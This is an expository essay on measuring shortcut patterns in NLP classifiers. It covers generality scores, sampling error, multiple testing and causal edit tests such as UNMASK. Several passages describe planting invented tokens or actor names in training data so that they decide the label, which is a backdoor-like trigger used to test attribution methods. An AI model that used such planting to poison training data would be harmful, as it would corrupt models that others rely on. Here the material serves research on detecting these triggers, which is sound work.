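Suppose we test a model on 10,000 inputs and find two patterns, one with a rare trigger that the model nearly always follows and one with a common trigger that it follows about half the time.

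| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the trigger | 500 | 3,000 |
| Model gives the label | 480 | 1,650 |
| Label is correct | 430 | 1,000 |
| Generality | 96% | 55% |
| True label rate | 86% | 33% |
| Fewest possible errors | 50 | 650 |
| Most possible errors | 90 | 3,000 |

A ranking by generality puts A first by a wide margin. But inputs with B contain at least 650 errors, while those with A contain at most 90. If severity means total errors on this dataset, B is clearly the place to start, although some of those errors may have nothing to do with the trigger. (With only two labels, the maximum for B would be 2,650.)

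Measures that include size don't all agree about this example. Suppose the base rate is 40% for both labels, so A has an excess of 56 points and B an excess of 15. Weighted relative accuracy multiplies the excess by coverage, which gives 0.028 for A and 0.045 for B, so B comes first. Klösgen's formula takes the square root of size, and A comes first. Atzmueller describes a family of measures of the form

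$$n^{\alpha}(p-p_0),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in the group. Here B overtakes A once the exponent $\alpha$ is above about 0.74. Klösgen leaves the exponent to the user, depending on whether size or strength matters more for the problem.

For total errors there is less room for choice. Every error counts once, so the exponent should be 1. The rate to subtract is also different, because a model can exceed its base rate and still be right. With $N$ inputs in the dataset, the smallest possible number of errors on inputs with the trigger is

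$$N\times c\times|g-q|.$$

This has almost the same form as weighted relative accuracy, but with the true label rate in place of the base rate.

There is still a case for ranking A first. Among inputs that contain the trigger but for which the label is wrong, the model gives the wrong label to at least 50 of 70 for A (71%) and at least 650 of 2,000 for B (32.5%). The possible ranges overlap, since the rate for B could be as high as 82.5%, but A looks worse to somebody who cares about the worst-hit group. Generality is closer to this meaning of severity than to total errors, though it still has to be read alongside the true label rate.

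### Words that a good model should use

A perfect model predicts a label exactly when that label is correct, so its generality equals the share of matching inputs that truly have the label. If 90 of 100 reviews containing "good" are positive, a perfect model that uses the whole review scores 90 on "good" → positive. A model that looks only at the word "good" and calls all 100 reviews positive scores 100, only ten points more.

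The contrast is much larger for an irrelevant word. If half the news articles that mention Spielberg are positive, a perfect model scores 50 on "Spielberg" → positive, while a model that relies entirely on the name scores 100. Generality is therefore least useful for detecting shortcuts based on words that are good evidence.

Joshi and colleagues explain the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if one replaced the feature in an input that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an input that has neither would produce the label. If $Y(x)$ is the correct label with the feature present and $Y(\neg x)$ the correct label with something else in its place, then

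$$PN=P\bigl(Y(\neg x)\ne l\mid x,\;Y=l\bigr),$$

$$PS=P\bigl(Y(x)=l\mid \neg x,\;Y\ne l\bigr).$$

Necessity and sufficiency are both averages over the contexts in which the feature might appear. A director's name scores low on both. Negation words often have high necessity and low sufficiency. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but nobody could choose the label without knowing whether "not" is there. But adding "not" to a random sentence often won't produce a contradiction.

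Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1-PS$, but they concede that this may be too strict for language, since context can change the effect of almost any word. Haraguchi and colleagues rely on the same idea when they keep words like "good" as candidates, and they classify most of their sentiment triggers as necessary but insufficient.

Researchers disagree about the ideal score for such a word. According to Joshi and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues (2021) take a stricter position and treat every single word that correlates with the label as spurious. On this view, a model's answers should be spread evenly among the labels whichever word is present, so the ideal generality on a three-label task would be 33. Joshi and colleagues reply that a model's answer should depend on a necessary word, and that this dependence is a problem only when the model ignores the other words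 it needs. Joshi and colleagues seem right about "good" in ordinary reviews, because a model that scored 33 would misread most of those reviews.

They also tested how a model performs without access to a feature, by repeatedly removing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect that feature in the model's internal representation. Removing word overlap, a necessary feature in inference, sharply reduced accuracy on the hard cases they examined, such as pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the data as an irrelevant cue. A developer who suppresses every high-scoring pattern may therefore make the model worse on the inputs that the shortcut gets wrong.

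The F1 test of Haraguchi and colleagues helps somewhat, but it only decides whether a pattern counts as a shortcut. If "good" passed the test, it would still get a high severity score mostly for correct behaviour. Subtracting the true label rate from the generality score removes that part. In the example of 100 reviews, the perfect model then has a difference of zero, and the model that always answers "positive" has a difference of ten points. But a model can also have a generality of 90, and so a difference of zero, while making 20 errors, if it calls ten positive reviews negative and all ten negative reviews positive.

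## How are patterns found and counted reliably?

Every calculation so far has started from a known trigger and a count of the inputs that contain it. In practice, researchers have to search for the trigger and decide which inputs count as containing it. Even then, a score from 100 inputs can easily be ten points off by chance.

### Does input reduction find what the model used?

Input reduction hides words for as long as the model's label stays the same. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) found that the remaining words often make no sense to people, even though one would expect them to be the words that produced the label. The paper tested a version that deletes words instead of hiding them. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, this shortened the hypotheses to 1.5 words on average. In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed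 man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "dancing". The model answered "contradiction" for both the full and the reduced hypothesis.

Crowd workers who saw the full hypotheses were 76% accurate on both entailments and contradictions. Those who saw the shortened hypotheses were 28% accurate on entailments and 61% accurate on contradictions. When workers chose between a hypothesis shortened by input reduction and one shortened at random, they preferred the one shortened by input reduction only 42% to 51% of the time.

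This alone doesn't discredit the search, because a shortcut is often a cue that no person would use. The more serious problem is that models tend to make confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. Feng and colleagues trained their inference model further to give uncertain predictions on shortened inputs. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 85.7%, but the shortened hypotheses grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Two models that do equally well on whole sentences can therefore yield different patterns, depending on how they handle fragments that would never occur in use.

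Haraguchi and colleagues mask words, which preserves the sentence's length. But a 20-token sentence with 18 tokens masked is also a strange input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that developers don't use the mask token when they train a model for its final task.

They also tested attribution methods, which score how much each token contributed to a prediction, by planting shortcuts in the training data. They added invented tokens to copies of real texts and let those tokens decide the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the harder versions, a token counted only if a second one was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. BERT trained with the planted examples classified at least 99.7% of such texts correctly, while BERT trained without them got 50%, so the planted tokens must have determined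 the answers.

A good attribution method should rank the planted tokens above all others. Integrated gradients, which Haraguchi and colleagues use to choose the masking order, often failed to do so. With its best settings on BERT, it found between 47% and 99% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut. On film reviews with a one-token shortcut, it found the token 99% of the time when the blank baseline consisted of mask tokens, but only 28% of the time when it consisted of padding. A simpler method, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token, found 87% to 100%. (The simpler method did much worse on an older type of network, so these results may not carry over to RoBERTa.)

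A bad ranking of words can make input reduction miss a pattern. Suppose the ranking puts the decisive word of a 20-word sentence near the bottom. The algorithm masks that word early, the label flips, and the search stops with perhaps 15 words still visible. Almost no new input contains all 15, so the pattern falls short of the 100-match minimum and is discarded.

Detection is even harder when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The attribution methods they tested, which included integrated gradients, could confirm reliance on a visible signal that the user already suspected. The methods didn't reliably expose the problem when the user had only images without the signal, and they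 sometimes flagged the signal in models that ignored it. In a study with 200 people, no explanation method helped participants who didn't know about the signal in advance. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown correlations.

For a generality score, misses matter more than false alarms because no later step can recover a pattern that the search missed. If input reduction returns a false alarm, such as a word that the model ignores in whole sentences, that word will usually score near the base rate on real inputs, unless it tends to occur alongside words that do affect the model's output.

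### Other ways to search

Wang and colleagues use attention scores, which show how much the model's summary of a text draws on each token, to find the important words in each of their two datasets. They then narrow the list by comparing the datasets and replacing words with synonyms, keeping the words whose replacement changes accuracy most.

After each step, three annotators judged whether each word really determines the sentiment of the sentences that contain it. The table shows the share of the top 50 words they judged to be shortcuts.

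| Dataset | Attention scores only | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing attention scores with integrated gradients on the first two datasets raised the final figures by only two and four points. Most of the improvement came from the later steps.

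These percentages measure whether people consider a word irrelevant, not whether the model uses it. An experiment with a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians comes closer to testing the model's use of words. The training biographies strongly linked gender to occupation, so the model was likely to rely on words like "she" and "mr". Of 12 such words, the search placed six in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

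Ravuru and Srivastava point out that comparing datasets assumes at least one of them lacks the shortcut, which is rarely true when crowd workers produced both from similar instructions. The comparison could miss a word like "never" because it matters on both datasets. Haraguchi and colleagues' method avoids this problem by keeping patterns that hold on both.

Another approach is to examine the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Researchers first find the heads that most influence the label, then attribute the decision to the tokens those heads draw information from. They can also switch a head off to check its role. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it still produces a list of tokens.

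Ravuru and Srivastava's search uses short code checks, which can express properties of the whole input, such as its length, that a list of tokens cannot. The language model GPT-4o writes the checks from unlabelled premise-hypothesis pairs, which it reads in batches of 40. One check is true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another is true when the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence.

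This search can also find sets of words that simpler statistics miss. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten single words most strongly linked to a label were all insults, while the ten patterns from Ravuru and Srivastava included terms for six of the eight demographic groups annotated in the dataset. Changing the language model made a modest difference on MNLI, where a second model proposed nine of the ten patterns that ranked highest with GPT-4o.

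GPT-4o reads the data but has no access to the classifier, so it may propose patterns that the classifier doesn't use. Ravuru and Srivastava test separately whether the classifier uses each pattern. Their method also can't express a pattern such as "the text sounds sarcastic", because no simple line of code can check for it.

### What counts as a match

A pattern's generality depends on which inputs count as containing its trigger, and there are several reasonable rules for deciding this. The table compares six of them on seven invented reviews, using the pattern "not", "good" → negative.

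| Review | Model's label | Whole words, any order | Case must match | Punctuation stays attached | "not" before "good" | "not" directly before "good" | Letters anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not good at all. | negative | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The sound is not good. | negative | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A good kettle and not expensive. | positive | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
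| Good value but it does not last. | negative | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| It is not very good. | negative | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing good about it. | negative | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Another good buy. | positive | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Generality** | | 4/5 = 80% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 5/7 = 71% |

The model's answers are the same in every column, but generality ranges from 67% to 100%. The last column matches "Nothing" and "Another" because both contain the letters n-o-t.

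Word-matching mistakes are easy to make. Ravuru and Srivastava instruct GPT-4o to match whole words unless partial matches are intended. Even so, one of their published checks for film reviews, which looks for "favorite" or "favorites" together with a negation, counts the letters "no" anywhere in the text as a negation, even inside "know". The reviews average 231 words, so nearly all of them must pass the negation part, and the pattern is in effect just "favorite". Another check removes punctuation from the search word instead of from the text, so it misses "never" at the end of a sentence.

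Code applies the same rule every time, and anyone can inspect it. Ravuru and Srivastava asked three language models whether a pattern was present, and the best one agreed with the code 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 85% on conditions that combined several parts.

Models like BERT and RoBERTa split rare words into pieces, so a search over tokens may return a single piece as the trigger. A piece such as "un" would match many unrelated words. Wang and colleagues avoid this by rejoining the pieces and adding up their attention scores before ranking words.

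For natural language inference, the rule must also specify which sentence to search. "Never" in a hypothesis suggests that the crowd worker was writing a contradiction, but "never" in the premise does not, because the premise was there before the worker started. Haraguchi and colleagues' triggers include the marker that separates the two sentences, but this marker appears in every pair, so it helps only if the matching rule also takes order into account.

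### Merging near-duplicates

A search often returns the same shortcut in several versions, such as "never" alone, "never" with "is", and a list of negation words that includes "never". If a developer treats these versions as separate patterns, one shortcut can fill the top of the ranking, and the developer will count many errors more than once when adding up the errors for each pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava merge duplicates in two rounds. The first compares only the descriptions of the patterns, which reduced 625 MNLI candidates to 395. After removing faulty checks, they had 301. The second round also compares the sets of inputs that two patterns match, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity:

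$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between two patterns equals 1 if they match exactly the same inputs and 0 if they have none in common. The method merges two patterns only if both their descriptions and their matches are similar, which left 172 patterns.

Requiring patterns to both match the same inputs and have similar descriptions before merging them can leave duplicates. In the film review results, one pattern lists words like "worst" and "lazy", and another lists words like "awful" and "horrible". The two patterns have identical statistics. According to the paper, they match the same sentences, but their descriptions are too different to merge. That explanation seems doubtful, because the lists share no words and the sentences average only 19 words. The published rates would also fit two patterns that match different sets of nine sentences, each with seven negative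 ones. Identical totals don't show that two patterns match the same inputs, so it's better to compare the inputs directly.

The choice of which version to keep also affects the score. Even after merging, three of the ten final MNLI patterns were versions of word overlap. The broadest, which requires more than two shared words, matched 89% of entailments, but only 39% of its matches were entailments, barely above the one in three expected by chance. The narrowest matched 26% of entailments, and 56% of its matches were entailments. In the second round of merging, Ravuru and Srivastava keep the version with the most matches, which favors broad, weak patterns. A developer who wants to know how strongly a model follows a cue may prefer to report several versions.

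### How large is the sampling error?

Generality is exact for the dataset on which somebody computes it. The uncertainty concerns other inputs from the same source, such as next month's reviews. With $n$ matches and a generality of $g$, written as a fraction, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{g+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{g(1-g)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

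With 100 matches and a generality of 60%, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. A true rate barely above the 50% cut-off would also fit the data, even though the measured score is ten points higher. Keeping the whole interval above 50% requires at least 97 matches for a score of 60%, 385 for 55%, and about 2,400 for 52%.

We can calculate intervals for the 2023 scores only if the table's counts are out-of-distribution, which they probably are. The following intervals for the four inference patterns assume that they are.

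| Pattern | Matches | Generality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" → contradiction | 1,515 | 80.3 | 78 to 82 |
| "soon" → neutral | 142 | 64.1 | 56 to 72 |
| "is", "always" → neutral | 102 | 60.8 | 51 to 70 |
| "not" → contradiction | 8,708 | 55.0 | 54 to 56 |

The intervals for "soon" and for "is", "always" overlap so much that their order means little. A cautious ranking would use the lower end of each interval. This would put "not" above "is", "always", because the score for "not", though lower, is much more certain.

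The formula assumes that the matches are independent, but one person may have written several of the matching hypotheses, or several reviews may describe the same product. Suppose the 100 matches come from 20 writers who wrote five each, and the model's answers to one writer's sentences have a correlation of 0.25. The 100 matches then carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, since $100/(1+4\times0.25)=50$, and the interval for a score of 60% widens to 46–72%.

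The interval also applies only to one trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI three times, changing only the random seed. On one group of HANS pairs, where the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, accuracy averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A developer who retrains a model should therefore measure its patterns again, even if the data are the same.

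### The highest scores are partly luck

Sampling error has a larger effect when somebody picks the highest scores from a long list. Suppose 1,000 patterns each match 100 inputs, and the model's true rate is 60% for all of them. The highest will score about 76% by chance, and on fresh inputs it will probably fall back to around 60%.

A higher base rate can push more useless patterns over a cut-off by chance. If 1,000 irrelevant triggers match 100 inputs each, about 17 of them will score above 50% when the base rate is 40%, but almost none will when it is 33%.

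The 2023 method partly avoids this because it extracts patterns from one dataset and scores them on another, so finding a pattern in the first dataset doesn't inflate its score on the second. But Haraguchi and colleagues then chose their eight examples partly for their high generality, so some of those scores are probably too high. The inflation is probably small for "never", which has 1,515 matches, and larger for "soon", which has 142.

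### Testing many patterns at once

The procedure of Ravuru and Srivastava reduces the role of luck. They apply it to the correct labels in training data, but the same steps work for generality if one uses the model's labels on out-of-distribution data instead:

1. Split the inputs at random into a discovery part and a validation part, with the same mix of labels in each. Ravuru and Srivastava put 30% in the validation part.
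2. In the discovery part, count how often the model gives the label with the trigger and without it. Fisher's exact test turns these counts into a p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong if the trigger and the label were unrelated.
3. Correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

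$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and keep the first $k$ patterns.

4. Test the surviving patterns again on the validation part, and report the generality measured there.

The correction in the third step controls the false-discovery rate, so on average at most 5% of the patterns it keeps should be flukes, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Ravuru and Srivastava also require an odds ratio of at least 1.5, which removes links that are real but weak. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the trigger is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

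Suppose the discovery part has 10,000 inputs, 100 of which contain the trigger, and the model gives the label to 40% of the rest. If the trigger's generality is 60%, the one-sided p-value is below 0.0001. If the generality is 52%, the p-value is about 0.01, which would pass an ordinary 5% test. But 172 patterns and three labels require 516 tests. If 40 patterns pass the correction, the threshold for the last of them is $40/516\times0.05$, or about 0.004. The pattern with a generality of 52% would fail, even though it is above the 50% cut-off.

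Retesting on the validation part removes most of the inflation from picking high scores, but it leaves fewer matches. A trigger with 100 matches overall would have about 30 in the validation part, where the interval around a score of 60% runs from 42% to 75%. After the retest, a developer who wants a more precise figure needs to collect more inputs.

A pattern can also pass every test on very few matches. The top-ranked MNLI pattern in Ravuru and Srivastava requires a word like "always" in the premise and a word like "never" in the hypothesis. Its published rates are consistent with just six matches in the validation part, five of them contradictions. That is enough to reject pure chance, but the interval around five out of six runs from 44% to 97%, so the strength of the link between the words and the label is almost unknown.

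A minimum count prevents such cases, but the right number depends on the purpose. Ravuru and Srivastava require only five matches, which may be enough to detect a link. Haraguchi and colleagues require 100, which is more sensible for estimating a percentage. In the 100,459 training pairs of ANLI's third round, 100 matches correspond to 0.1% coverage. In a dataset of 5,000 inputs, the same minimum would remove every pattern with coverage below 2%.

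Wang and colleagues use a gradual penalty instead. They subtract $\lambda/\log(1+c)$ from a token's importance, where $c$ is the token's count and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. They describe the results as not very sensitive to $\lambda$, but the top 50 tokens for $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=10$ have only 56% in common.

Both approaches exclude rare patterns by design, however strongly the model follows them. A rare pattern can still do serious harm if its trigger becomes common later, so a developer should keep a separate list of the patterns that fell below the minimum and collect or write more inputs with their triggers.

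## Does the model use the pattern, or does it only occur alongside the prediction?

A generality score measures how often the trigger and the model's answer occur together. More data makes the score more precise but can't establish that the trigger produced the answer. For example, the pattern "never" → contradiction scores 80.3, with an interval only about four points wide. A model that ignored the word "never" could still get that score if something else in the same sentences led it to answer "contradiction".

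### Other explanations for a high score

One possibility is that most of the answers are simply correct. Let $q$ be the true label rate. Among inputs with the trigger, let $t$ be the share of true cases to which the model gives the label, and $r$ the share of the other cases to which it wrongly gives the label. Then

$$g=q\,t+(1-q)\,r.$$

Suppose a model finds 90% of contradictions and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other pairs, whether or not "never" is present. If 80% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions, the model predicts contradiction for 73% of them, which is the pattern's generality. If 30% of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, it predicts contradiction for 30.5% of them. The gap is 42.5 points, even though the model treats both kinds of pair the same way. Haraguchi and colleagues do not report the true label rate for "never" in ANLI, so their score can't rule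 out a model like this one.

The F1 drop, which they treat as evidence that the pattern misleads the model, could also occur because the inputs with the trigger are harder. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent language models repeat their answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. In those cases the models ignore "not", which is the opposite of relying on it too heavily, but both faults would lower F1.

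Joshi and colleagues show that how heavily a model appears to rely on word overlap depends on the inputs used to test it. RoBERTa got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, compared with 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with similarly high overlap. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. Many HANS pairs depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of overlap.

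The mix of labels can also lower F1, as it may have done for the sentiment patterns in the 2023 study.

### Looking only where the label is wrong

The cheapest improvement is to drop the inputs for which the pattern's label is correct. On the remaining inputs, a model that relies on the trigger should give the wrong label more often when the trigger is present. This means comparing

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(f(x)=l\mid \text{trigger present},\,y\ne l)$$

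with the same rate on inputs that lack the trigger.

In an invented example, 200 new sentence pairs contain "never" but are not contradictions. The model wrongly labels 60 of them (30%) as contradictions. It makes the same mistake on 480 of 6,000 non-contradictory pairs without "never" (8%). A higher rate of true contradictions among pairs with "never" cannot explain this gap, because none of the pairs compared are contradictions.

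Ravuru and Srivastava use a comparison of this kind in UNMASK, as a screen before more demanding tests. It needs only the correct labels, which the F1 test needs anyway. They run it on the training data and require a p-value below 0.01. All ten MNLI patterns that reached the screen passed it on both BERT and RoBERTa. Eight patterns made of sentiment words also passed on film reviews, but failed when the researchers tested them by editing the words out.

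Comparing error rates on positive reviews with and without "terrible" doesn't show whether the model relies on the word. Positive reviews that contain "terrible" probably contain other complaints too, which makes them harder to classify, so a model could get more of them wrong without relying on that word in particular. Matching the two groups on length or topic would help, but it can't account for every difference. To find out whether the word itself matters, researchers have to change it and check whether the prediction changes.

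### Inserting the trigger

An insertion test adds the trigger to inputs that lack it, in a way that leaves the correct answer alone, and counts how often the model's output moves to the pattern's label. If $x_i^{+w}$ is input $x_i$ with the trigger added, the average effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{+w})=l]-\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=l]\Bigr).$$

Replacing a cue to see whether the prediction changes works best for irrelevant cues such as names. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name went with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. The model classified 84.1% of positive test reviews correctly with the original actor's name, but only 54.3% when it was replaced with the "negative" actor's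 name. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor's name. The reviews were otherwise identical, so the swap must have caused the change.

Because any swap of names might lower a model's accuracy, Eshuijs and colleagues also compared the planted name with random names. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with random names and 63.5% with the "negative" actor, so the drop was specific to the planted name. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which reuses these reviews, describes the actor names as semantically loaded. GPT-2 had probably been trained on text about some of the actors before it was trained on any reviews, so a swap also brings in those associations.

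Negation is harder to insert, because "not" usually changes the meaning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by adding a clause that is always true, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. On 3,000 MNLI pairs, the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

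Not all of this drop comes from the negation. In another version of the test, Yuan and colleagues added clauses without negation, such as "and red is red", and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4%. We can't subtract one drop from the other, because they repeated the plain clauses five times but added the negated clause only once. A better control would add one plain clause of the same length in the same place. Counting only the answers that changed to "contradiction" would also help, because any wrong answer lowers accuracy.

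### Removing the trigger

Alternatively, one can remove the trigger from inputs that already contain it. If the trigger is a name, any change in the model's answer is a fault. If it is a word needed to determine the answer, such as "not", removing it often changes the correct answer, so the rest of the input has to be rephrased to keep the correct answer the same.

Ravuru and Srivastava automate this in UNMASK. The search described earlier leaves 172 distinct patterns for MNLI. After the statistical tests, they discard patterns that appear in more than 90% of the inputs with the associated label, since these patterns may be part of the label's definition. They also discard patterns whose label is correct for fewer than 35% of their matches. They score the rest by giving equal weight to odds ratio, coverage and the share of matches with the associated label. Where several patterns tend to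 occur together, they keep only the best one. They then test the top ten.

For each of these patterns, GPT-4o rewrites training examples that contain it. GPT-4o is told to make a minimal edit that keeps the relationship between the two sentences, without replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym or introducing any of the other known patterns.

Each edit then has to pass two checks. The pattern's code runs on the new text to confirm the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, also labels the new pair without seeing the original label, and its label must match the original. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with the feedback and its earlier attempts, up to three times. Producing and checking the edits for all ten patterns cost about $7.

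The classifier reads both versions. With $x_j$ as the original and $x_j^{-w}$ as the edited input, the effect is the change in the probability that the classifier assigns to the pattern's label:

$$\Delta p_j=p(l\mid x_j^{-w})-p(l\mid x_j).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model uses a pattern if the average falls by more than three percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

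The published example shows how hard it is to remove negation cleanly. The premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The edit changes "neither" and "no one" to "cannot" and "unknown", and the pair is still a contradiction. The edit passes the code check because the list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". But the edited hypothesis still contains a negation, so the prediction of a model that relies on negation in general may hardly change. Leftover negations like this make the measured effect too small.

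### Ten patterns and two models

The table gives the verdicts, which were the same for all three training runs of each model. The published changes in probability are averages over three runs. They are probably for BERT, since the paper reports changes below three points for RoBERTa on three of the patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited inputs | Change (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
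|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
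| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one of the sentences | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Is", "was", "are" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
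| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six. A pattern's strength in the data is a poor guide to its effect on the model. The three overlap patterns have odds ratios of only about 3, but removing them changes the output most. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, is the only one the test confirmed in neither model.

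This last result doesn't confirm that the models use the pattern, but it is only weak evidence that they don't, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava read it. The average change was −7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed. This pattern failed because only 27 distinct inputs survived the editing. The paper puts the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, but that figure matches a 5% significance threshold. At the 1% threshold the study used, the chance is about 15%. With the same average and spread, around 70 inputs would have been enough to pass.

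The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more informative because both models were tested on the same edits. The difference is clearest for the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, where the t-statistic was −3.13 for BERT but −0.11 for RoBERTa, whose answers hardly changed on average. The other two differences are less clear. Dividing RoBERTa's t-statistics by the square root of the number of inputs gives an average change of about 0.2 standard deviations for both patterns, about the same as for negation words in the hypothesis, which passed with 421 inputs. But more inputs alone would not have reversed the verdicts on the two patterns, because their average changes were under three points.

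The edited inputs all come from examples for which the pattern's label is correct, so a drop in probability means the model became less sure of the right answer. These effects show that the model relies on the trigger in cases where it helps, but they don't measure harm. Measuring harm would require making the same edits to inputs that contain the trigger but for which the pattern's label is wrong, and counting how many errors disappear.

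There is indirect evidence that the confirmed patterns also cause errors. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with several methods designed to weaken its reliance on them. The best method raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points.

### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on data where they expected it to find nothing. They trained BERT on two sets of film reviews, short sentences from SST-2 and full reviews from IMDB, and searched each for patterns. The top ten patterns in each set all consisted of sentiment words. On average, more than 80% of the inputs matching a pattern had its associated label. Only five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB matched enough inputs for the edit test.

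The test confirmed none of the five patterns and none of the eight. The average changes were −0.3 and −0.7 points, and no pattern was significant even at the 5% level. According to the paper, this is the right result because sentiment words express what the task measures.

In 2023, Haraguchi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the same kind of word. They flagged "worst" as a shortcut for negative and "Excellent" as a shortcut for positive. The word lists in UNMASK's IMDB patterns include both words.

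Haraguchi and colleagues tested a three-label RoBERTa model on reviews from a new source, while Ravuru and Srivastava tested two-label BERT models on the kind of reviews those models were trained on. The two-label task has no neutral label, so it has no counterpart to the mixed three-star reviews that Haraguchi and colleagues blame for the failures.

The tests also measure different things. An edit that removes "worst" but preserves the sentiment leaves a review whose remaining text still supports a negative label. IMDB reviews are long, and most negative ones probably contain several complaints, so even a model that only counted positive and negative words would barely change its output when one was removed. The result therefore shows that BERT's prediction rarely depends on any one of these words when the rest of the review supports the same label. It doesn't establish the paper's claim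 that BERT has "learned to ignore" them.

For Haraguchi and colleagues, the important case is a review that contains "worst" but in which the rest of the text points to a different label. A model might label a mixed review negative because it contains "worst", and also label a thoroughly negative review negative without it, so both published results could be true of the same model. A direct test would remove "worst" from three-star reviews that the RoBERTa model labels negative, while keeping the verdict mixed, and check whether the label changes to neutral.

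### What else an edit changes

An edit that removes a trigger also changes the sentence's wording, length and rhythm, and any of these can affect a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam cases to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Switching the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias.

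They then reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The comparison can still detect real effects. For example, switching the gender to female in short biographies made a model favor "nurse" over "professor" slightly more. This shift almost never changed the model's answer, so counting changed labels would barely have detected it. This is a reason to record probabilities, as UNMASK does, and not only labels.

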